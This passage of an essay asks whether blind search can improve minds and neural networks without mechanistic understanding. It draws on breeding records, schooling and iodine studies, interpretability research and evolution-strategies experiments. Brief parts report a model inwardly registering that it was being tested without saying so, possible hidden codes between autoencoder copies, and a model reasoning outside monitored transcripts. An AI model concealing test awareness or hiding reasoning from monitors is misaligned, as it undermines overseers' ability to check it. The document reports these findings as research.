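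The evolutionary trade-offs that limited the brain may have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A brain that used more could have been fatal when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries can easily get the extra calories. A treatment that gave the brain more energy might therefore help now, even though natural selection would have worked against it in the past.

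People may also want something that evolution did not favour. Contraception is a simple and very effective change to how the body works, but natural selection would obviously work against an ability to switch off one's own fertility.

The remaining possibility is that evolution could not produce the improvement. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of diamond tooth enamel, which probably no organism could grow. Other improvements may have no gradual route. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution may be unable to eliminate it step by step, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Some improvements also take too long to spread. A gene variant that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% to 50% of the population, which is 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

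Stimulants do fairly well on this test. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate and amphetamine help people concentrate on one task but make them less aware of their surroundings, which would be a disadvantage around predators but is a reasonable trade-off in an office. They are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists understand its other functions poorly.

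The same question applies to neural networks. If a small change to the weights would make a model a better researcher, why did training not already make that change? Training may have rewarded something else, such as predicting text, or the developer may have stopped when the budget ran out. In either case, the model could be improved further, whether or not anyone understands the weights.

### How to separate tuning from ignorance

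The drug trials cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both imply that drugs will do little for healthy people. Bostrom and Sandberg draw on both. They point out that even improving a car requires a fair understanding of how it works, and the 2021 version says that nobody with a complete mechanistic understanding of the body would need the challenge.

When scientists know how to change a trait that evolution has tuned, changing it can help show whether ignorance was the only obstacle to improving it. If it was, the improvement should have little downside, but if evolution had already struck a good balance, the improvement should make something else worse. Geneticists engineered "Doogie" mice to have better memories, and Bostrom and colleagues note that these mice are also more sensitive to pain. That is consistent with evolution having struck a good balance, though one strain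 of mice is not enough to establish it.

The opposite case is a better test of the third premise, that blind search on a complex mind gives small gains that do not compound. In this case, people try to improve a trait that they do not understand but that evolution never pushed to its limit. If the main obstacle to improving a trait is ignorance of how it works, they should make no progress, but if it is that evolution has already tuned the trait, they could make large gains. Farmers and plant breeders have long worked on traits like this, such as the weight of chickens and the oil content of maize, which natural selection never maximised.

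### Chickens and maize

Researchers in Canada have kept two lines of meat chicken without further selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. According to the University of Alberta, the poultry scientist Martin Zuidhof and his team raised both lines and a 2005 commercial line on identical diets. At 56 days, birds averaged 905 grams in the 1957 line, 1,808 in the 1978 line and 4,202 in the 2005 line. Breeders had made chickens 4.6 times as heavy in 48 years, a gain of a little over 3% a year.

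They did this without knowing which genes make a chicken grow. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, says that much of the science behind breeding has "unashamedly" treated the animal as a "black box". Its central formula is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S.

S is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole flock. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the expected improvement in the next generation. Hill puts the heritability of weight in meat chickens at about 25%. If a flock averages 1,000 grams and the breeder picks parents that average 1,200, their chicks should average 1,000 + 0.25 × 200 = 1,050 grams. The breeder has to weigh the birds and keep records, but doesn't need a theory of how they grow.

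Geneticists later tried to speed up breeding by finding the individual genes behind traits such as milk yield, but this partial knowledge of the mechanism helped less than better statistics did. Hill judged that the search for genes had brought little return in livestock. He was much more enthusiastic about genomic selection, in which breeders read thousands of markers across an animal's DNA and use past records to estimate how much each region adds to the trait, without working out what any gene does. When US researchers used it to predict the milk yield of bulls' daughters, accuracy rose from 0.32 to at least 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

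The longest record comes from maize. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began analysing kernels from individual ears and replanting from the ears with the most oil. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews more than a century of this work. Each year, the researchers replanted from roughly one ear in five. Oil rose from 4.7% of the kernel to 22.4% after 100 generations, far beyond anything in unselected maize.

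The gains in oil slowed only slightly, from 0.22 percentage points per generation in the first nine generations to 0.16 in generations 59 to 100, which means the gain shrank by an average of about 0.4% per generation. The researchers also selected a parallel line for low oil, which stalled only because its kernels had almost no oil left.

Scientists later learned some of the genetics by studying the lines. Lab Manager's *Yield-Boosting Stay-Green Gene Identified from 118-Year-Old Experiment in Corn* reports that they traced an unplanned difference between the high-protein and low-protein lines to a gene, and that switching it off raised the yield of elite hybrids by 4.6 bushels an acre.

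If breeding counts as blind search, it is a strong counterexample to the third premise, at least for bodies. If it counts as something better because breeders measure every candidate and use statistics, the second premise is false.

### Why selection compounds and a pill does not

Gains from selective breeding can accumulate across generations. A fast-growing hen passes part of her advantage to her chicks, so the next round of selection starts from a higher average. A pill's effect ends when the drug leaves the body, and none of the benefit carries over to the next person who takes it.

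Selection could still run out of variation, but this happens surprisingly slowly. Suppose 50 genes affect oil content and the helpful version of each has a frequency of one in five, which is close to Dudley's estimates for the original maize. The chance that a plant inherits the helpful version from both parents at all 50 genes is 0.2 to the power of 100, or about one in 10^70, so no field has ever contained such a plant. But selection makes the helpful versions more common, and sexual reproduction reshuffles them every generation, so combinations that were once extremely rare become common. Mutation also adds new variants. When the Illinois researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the lines began to move back, which showed that useful variation remained.

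Chicken breeders can also test many candidates at once. A hen can have about 120 chicks a year and a rooster close to 1,000, whereas a cow may have only one calf. Zuidhof says this is why cattle have not improved as fast. An AI that can train and score many small models is much closer to the chicken breeder than to the cattle breeder in this respect.

The gains from breeding last and add up, but a heavier chicken doesn't make its breeder any better at selecting the next generation. The maize and chickens are therefore good evidence that improvement need not stall, but they don't support an intelligence explosion.

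### Selection for intelligence

Weight and oil content are much simpler traits than intelligence. In the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats at the University of California, Berkeley, for a trait closer to intelligence, their performance in a maze. He ran the rats through a maze with 17 choice points, counted their wrong turns, and bred the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. By about the seventh generation, the scores of the two lines hardly overlapped. Further selection separated them only a little more.

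The large gain in maze performance also turned out to be narrow. In 1949, Lloyd Searle found that Tryon's "bright" rats had no general advantage on other tests and that the lines differed in motivation and fearfulness. In 1958, R. M. Cooper and John Zubek tested rats from different lines, which other researchers had bred for good and bad maze performance. Under ordinary laboratory conditions, the bright rats made 117 errors on average and the dull ones 164. When raised in bare cages, both lines made about 170. When raised in stimulating cages with toys and tunnels, the bright rats made 111 and the dull ones 120. The stimulating cages thus reduced the dull rats' errors by 44, almost as much as the 47-error gap between the lines under ordinary conditions.

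Nobody has tried anything similar in people, but in 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much selecting embryos could raise IQ. They assumed that a genetic test could predict IQ differences among a couple's embryos, and that the predictions would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of 100 would add 18.8. Repeating the best-of-ten choice over ten generations, using eggs and sperm grown from embryonic cells, would add at most about 130 points, and fewer if returns diminished.

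The calculation illustrates why repetition matters more than the size of a single search, but it depends on a very good genetic test and on technology that did not exist. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the tests then available would add about 2.5 points on average, though outcomes for individual children would vary widely.

### Schooling

The best evidence of a lasting gain in intelligence itself comes from schooling. More intelligent children tend to stay in education longer, so researchers cannot simply compare people with more and less schooling. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies designed to get around this problem, with more than 600,000 participants. An additional year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the type of study.

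The highest estimates of schooling's effect on IQ come from studies that compare children born just before and just after the cutoff for starting school. These children are nearly the same age but can differ by a full year of school. The studies found an average gain of 5.2 points from the extra year, but they mostly tested children of about ten, so they cannot show how long the gain lasts.

Other studies use laws that made children stay in school longer. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, researchers compared more than 100,000 men who took a military IQ test at 19 and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of school. The average across all studies of this type is 2.1 points. Participants in these studies were tested at an average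 age of 48, so the benefit seems to last for decades.

The lowest estimate, 1.2 points, comes from comparing people who had the same score when young but spent different lengths of time in education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that even this is too high for higher education, because a single early test measures ability imperfectly. If two teenagers get the same score and only one goes to university, that one was probably somewhat more able already, and the comparison mistakes this earlier difference for an effect of university.

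By the middle estimate, a year of school adds about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly as much as one dose of modafinil. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports a similar figure, 0.16, from a method that uses genetic differences between people. Unlike the effect of modafinil, the effect of a school year persists, and children have ten or more years of school. If every year added as much as the last, ten years would add about 20 IQ points. That is an extrapolation, since the laws in these studies changed schooling by only a year or two.

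Nobody knows how schooling does this. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob called for research on the mechanism, and Medical Xpress (2018) reports that they left open whether an extra year changes the brain or just makes students better at taking tests. Judd, Kievit and Lerch (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff for a 1972 British reform that raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16. They found no effect on any structural measure, whole-brain or regional. But only about 10% of these participants would have left school earlier without the reform, so the study could have missed anything short of a very large effect.

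The evolutionary challenge also has a good answer in the case of schooling. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and that writing is a recent invention. Evolution has therefore had little opportunity to tune the brain for the abstract problems found in schools and IQ tests. Teachers are guided by what they know about their subjects and which pupils are struggling, but none of that knowledge is about neurons. The closest equivalent in AI is more training on better data.

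### Iodine

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that a developing brain needs, and people in many inland and mountainous regions get too little from their food. In 2005, Ming Qian and colleagues combined Chinese studies of about 12,000 children. Those in severely deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than those in areas with enough iodine. Giving iodine to women during pregnancy raised their children's scores by almost 9 points.

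American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil later estimated that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. One of the largest known improvements in human intelligence was therefore a side effect of preventing goitre, which required doctors to understand that the thyroid needs iodine but not how a brain reasons.

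JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, uses iodine as a counterexample to the idea that evolution has left no easy gains. The counterexample is limited because iodine repairs a deficiency. People who already get enough iodine do not benefit from more, and correcting the deficiency does not lead to a second improvement of the same size.

### Conditions for success and costs of selecting blindly

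Iodine worked without a long search because the damage came from the lack of a single substance. Breeders had to search, and they succeeded because they could easily measure the traits they wanted, test large numbers of candidates and keep every gain. Schools meet these conditions more loosely, with exams, millions of pupils and skills that last. The trials of cognitive enhancers also had measurable targets, but they tested few candidates and produced no lasting gains to build on.

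Even a search that meets every condition eventually reaches a limit. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that fast-growing chickens now reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms in 34 or 35 days, and that pushing growth to its apparent biological limit would save only another 1.2 days. Progress on this measure may be close to stalling, though only after an enormous total gain.

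The more immediate problem is that selection can damage traits the breeder does not measure. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern chicken's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a line unselected since the 1950s. The heart and lungs have not kept up with this muscle's demand for oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* links the mismatch to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that can kill the bird, though *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* states that fast growth does not inevitably cause heart failure. Selection for growth also weakened chickens' legs, and *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that it works against fertility.

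Breeders have reversed some of this damage with the same black-box methods. Hill reports that leg strength and survival improved once breeders gave those traits more weight when choosing parents. But they first had to notice that the birds were lame or dying. Someone who understood how much oxygen the extra muscle would need could have predicted the strain on the heart before breeding the birds.

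## How much of a model's workings can be read, by researchers or by the model itself

The argument's first premise is that present AI lacks mechanistic understanding of its own weights. This could be wrong if researchers have worked out enough of the mechanism to give the AI their results, or if the AI has some access to its own workings that researchers lack.

Most interpretability research looks first at a model's activity and then at its weights. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activity is the numbers the network calculates as it processes a particular text. A neuron in a language model combines many of these numbers into one, and it fires when the result is far from zero.

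### Features and neurons

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One in an early image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped studying single neurons and looked for features, patterns of activity that each stand for one recognisable thing. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list.

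The rewritten version of a model's activity leaves a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that substituting it for the real activity at a single layer usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. A project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in 2023, by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

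*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more strictly on a related model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off. Replacing the neurons' output with a simulation based on their descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

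These are good results, but 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge will probably pick out the right passage, along with about 50 wrong ones.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model hardly needs most of its neurons at any given moment, since silencing the weakest 92% of neuron outputs raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same rise in error and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each word or word fragment in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if every neuron is easy to describe, explaining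 a single prediction takes more work as models grow.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the neurons together write a program or prove a theorem.

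### Circuits for particular behaviours

A circuit is a set of features or neurons whose connections produce a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced the circuit Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the answer, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

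This is mechanistic understanding as the argument defines it, because the researchers knew enough about the parts to predict what a change would do. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each success explained only one answer to one prompt and could take hours of work.

A feature can be active without contributing to the answer, which is part of why a model's workings are hard to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. They responded to similar text and favoured similar words, but suppressing the first changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into others that deal with the numerical colour codes used in web pages. With that feature suppressed, the model gave the code for blue when asked for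 the code for green.

Another difficulty is that a model seems to store each fact in several places. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Shone and Dunlap still think facts are readable, because the neurons involved generally stand for related concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name John for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John, so it leaves out the simplest explanation of what the neuron does.

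### Translating activity into text

A newer approach translates a model's activity directly into sentences, without first breaking it into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe a list of numbers representing the model's activity, and the second learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

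Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these translations to find cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this. They confirmed the findings with other methods.

That confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true. The two copies could in principle pass information in a private code that looks like an ordinary sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, but a reader still can't assume that any single description is true.

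Simpler tools can also read what a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved one that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, like Texas in the Dallas example.

By December 2026, this kind of work had become more important to Anthropic than explaining everything about a model. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components, but over the previous year had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable and now supports monitors that Anthropic runs in production.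 The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Two leading teams changing course is fairly strong evidence that complete understanding is not close, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, because Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers urgently need other ways to monitor it. A model with this ability would also learn less about how it reached its answers from rereading its own transcripts.

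So the first premise is true if "mechanistic understanding" means a complete account, but not if a partial account counts. Interpretability researchers have many causal findings like the one behind the new narcolepsy drug, although most concern narrow behaviours and few concern anything as general as skill at research.

### Whether a model notices its own activity

A model might know things about itself that researchers have not worked out. Simply asking it is a poor test, because it has learned from huge amounts of text how people describe their thoughts and can imitate them. To avoid this problem, Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

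To inject the idea of capital letters, he recorded the model's activity as it read a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents capitals. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into it, added those numbers to its activity in some trials but not others, and asked whether it detected anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

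The wording of the question matters. If a researcher plants the concept "love" in a model and asks what it is thinking about, the planted numbers may simply push it to write "love" at the end of its sentence. If the researcher instead asks whether anything is unusual, the model needs an extra step to answer yes. It also has to answer before the planted concept has affected its writing, because otherwise it could work out what happened by reading its own words.

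Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength for the injection. The other models he tested did worse. In another experiment, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. The model normally described the word as an accident, but when he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it described the word as intended. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier activity as well as the text.

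Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail and that the method puts them in an unnatural situation. Models also added details about how the planted thought felt, which nobody can check and they may have made up. Lindsey did not directly show that the model represents its own state rather than using some shallower mechanism that detects anything odd.

Later work shows that success depends heavily on the concept and the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts, and the model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the rest less often. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that anyone had planted a concept, even though its internal activity contained a clear signal that someone had. That signal weakened in the final layers.

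When researchers gave the Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection of planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. It also got better at naming which of nine concepts they had planted. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept's identity, up from 0.61, out of a possible 3.17. A model may therefore have more information about itself than it normally reports, though still not very much.

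These experiments all concern a model's activity rather than its weights. A model that detects a planted concept has not found the weights that represent it, just as someone who notices a tune in their head doesn't learn which synapses store it. An AI would need to know which weights represent what to choose edits to them, so even a perfect score on Lindsey's test would not refute the first premise.

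### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Models can give confident but wrong accounts of their own methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the answer, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

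Training may help models explain their own workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their features represent, how their internal activity affects their answers, and which words in a prompt influence the result. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds. A model generally explained its own workings better than a different model did, even a considerably more capable one, which is the best evidence that a model has some special access to itself.

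However, the correct explanations used for training came from existing interpretability methods, so researchers needed a way to find the answers before they could teach a model to give them. A model trained this way could make interpretability research much faster, but trusting it on questions those methods can't answer would be risky.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models without such training in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) and found no special access to their own workings. They asked each model about grammar and likely next words, then compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences and words. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. A model that answers well may therefore be drawing on general knowledge of language that any similar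 model has.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that current models show only "quasi-introspection". They suggest this may be partly because the models have incomplete access to their own parameters and limited computational depth.

### Better access than neuroscientists have

AI developers can observe a neural network in more detail than neuroscientists can observe a living brain. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that a neural network is a set of simulated neurons on a computer, so the person with the computer can see the neurons, how they connect and which ones activate. A brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain.

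Exact copies may be an even bigger advantage. If a developer changes one weight in a copy of a model, then runs both versions on the same input with any randomness held fixed, any difference in their output must come from that weight. People differ from one another and from day to day, so a drug trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A developer can also undo a harmful change by loading the old file, while the volunteers in the knapsack experiment had to wait at least a week between drugs.

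This makes experiments easy to run, but each one shows only how one change affected one output. Explaining how the parts work together requires knowing which changes to try and what the results have in common. If the largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for one word, they form about 41 billion pairs. At 1,000 tests a second, switching off each pair in turn would take 16 months for that word alone, and many facts depend on more than two neurons. Biologists face a smaller version of the same problem with the roundworm, Chiang's example.

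The AI starts with less access than its developer, because a deployed language model normally receives text or images and never sees its own weights. If someone gave it the file of weights, the length would be a problem. With each weight written as one word, a model with 10 billion weights would fill 100,000 novels of 100,000 words each. The AI would have to study the file much as a human researcher does, by running experiments and using tools, though it could use many copies of itself at once.

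### AI agents as interpretability researchers

The argument's conclusion holds only until interpretability improves, and AI may do much of the work of improving it. Cammarata expects agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that people can't match. In an early example, agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested.

Agents have also had some success in finding out what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their translation tool and asked them to investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that caused the misbehaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons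 generally detected it better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which require no understanding of the model.

Working out causes is harder for agents than writing descriptions. In a preliminary test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick out which of three to five similar-looking features, like the two features for green, caused a particular answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the standard information about each feature, and 0.355 when the researchers also showed it which later features each candidate connects to. With five candidates, a score of 0.355 would put the right feature between second and third place on average, compared with third by guessing. The test covered only ten groups of features, so the exact size of the improvement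 is uncertain.

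## Experiments that change trained weights, with and without interpretability

Interpretability researchers and their AI agents can now explain parts of what a model does. If self-improvement stalls for lack of understanding, people who use these explanations to change a model should get better results than people who change it without them. Experimenters can compare the two approaches using copies of one model and the same set of problems.

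### What training leaves to improve

If training has tuned a network as natural selection tuned the brain, most random edits should make it worse at whatever training rewarded. The network should have more room to improve on tasks that training did not target, such as arithmetic puzzles.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, observed both effects in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. They made 300 random edits, each changing every weight slightly, and tested the edited copies on a small version of Sudoku and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

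Random edits to the original model left the average score about the same, and some edited copies beat the original. After 100 rounds of training on the puzzles, random edits clearly lowered the average score. After 500 rounds on Sudoku, the typical edited copy scored far below the trained model. Algernon's Law therefore seems to hold for networks too, but only on tasks they have already been trained on.

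### Random edits against reinforcement learning

Developers normally improve a trained model with more gradient training. When a program can check the answers, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, the program scores the attempts, and gradient updates make the successful ones more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one of its models from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard mathematics competition. Results like this, which do not require anyone to know which weights the model used for mathematics, are the standard for judging any other way of changing weights.

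Evolution strategies are a much blinder method. The experimenter makes 30 copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all. The experimenter then shifts the original model's weights slightly towards the noise patterns that scored above average and away from those that scored below, and repeats the process. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two standard kinds of reinforcement learning on Countdown, allowing each the same number of puzzle attempts. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

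| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies on all of them. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Evolution strategies did not need the penalty. The results show that a search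 with no gradient and no theory can produce large gains in a network with billions of weights. The models were small and the tasks narrow, so the results don't show that random edits would beat reinforcement learning at the scale of a leading model.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) created up to 5,000 copies of one starting model, each with a random edit to its weights. They kept the 50 copies that scored best on a few hundred problems and had them vote on the answer to each new problem. With equal training computation, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. The comparison gave the random edits an advantage, though, because the reinforcement learning models usually answered only once. On Countdown, all the methods scored fairly close together when each used a vote over 50 answers.

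Larger models had a higher proportion of helpful edits close to their existing weights. Most of these helpful edits were specialised, so one that helped with mathematics might harm chemistry. The method did not improve GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and barely improved networks that started from random weights.

Some of the gains were also only in formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, the vote raised Qwen 2.5 3B's score from about 56% to 86.7%. Of that increase, 19 points came from putting already correct answers in the right format, and about 12 came from problems the model had previously got wrong.

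Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then showed that getting them doesn't require changing the weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random bias toward some words over others, kept the copies that scored best, and combined their answers by vote. They also tried asking the unchanged model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from OLMo 3 7B, an open model.

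| Task | Unchanged model | Average of the best weight edits | Vote among edited models | Vote with random word preferences | Vote among the unchanged model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 62.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder problems) | 38.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
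| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 31.9 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Most of the improvement from guessing and voting therefore comes from the vote. Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of the 50 best edited models into a single model, which scored about the same as the original on most tasks. Selection matters more for weak models, whose answers are too unreliable for a simple majority vote.

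This objection does not apply to evolution strategies, which produce a single model that answers once. Gan and Isola also made some of the benefit of voting permanent by training one model on answers from the 50 voters. This raised a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 from 79.8% to 84.3% on the school problems, compared with 87.1% for the vote itself. An AI could build on that model in the next round, which it could not do with a vote alone.

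### Why blind search works here

In Fisher's model, a searcher with 7 billion equally important traits would need about 24 billion tries to halve its distance to the optimum. Dailey and colleagues improved a model with 7 billion weights in 15,000 tries, using 500 rounds of 30 copies. *Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to argue that such a search should fail and that testing more copies would hardly help.

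The geometry is correct, but a searcher can still learn by comparing edits that do no good themselves. Dailey and colleagues found that, partway through training, all 30 edited copies were usually worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Suppose the current model scores 60 and three edited copies score 50, 52 and 57. The update compares the copies with their own average of 53, so it moves the model towards the third edit and away from the first two.

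The model then takes a step much smaller than the trial edits it learned from, about one-eleventh as long with the settings Dailey and colleagues used. Larger trial edits produce measurable differences in score, and the smaller step avoids most of the damage. When the researchers used trial edits a tenth of the size, more copies beat the current model but training made less progress, because random variation in the scores hid the useful differences.

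Even so, nearly all of each step is sideways movement. For a model with d weights and N tested copies, the sideways part is about √(d/N) times as long as the useful part, or roughly 15,000 times as long with 7 billion weights and 30 copies. Drift on that scale would severely harm an organism in Fisher's model, but a language model still works because changes in most directions barely affect its performance on the task.

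Evidence that fine-tuning needs few dimensions goes back to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). Gan and Isola cite a more extreme result from 2026, in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by adjusting only 13 numbers.

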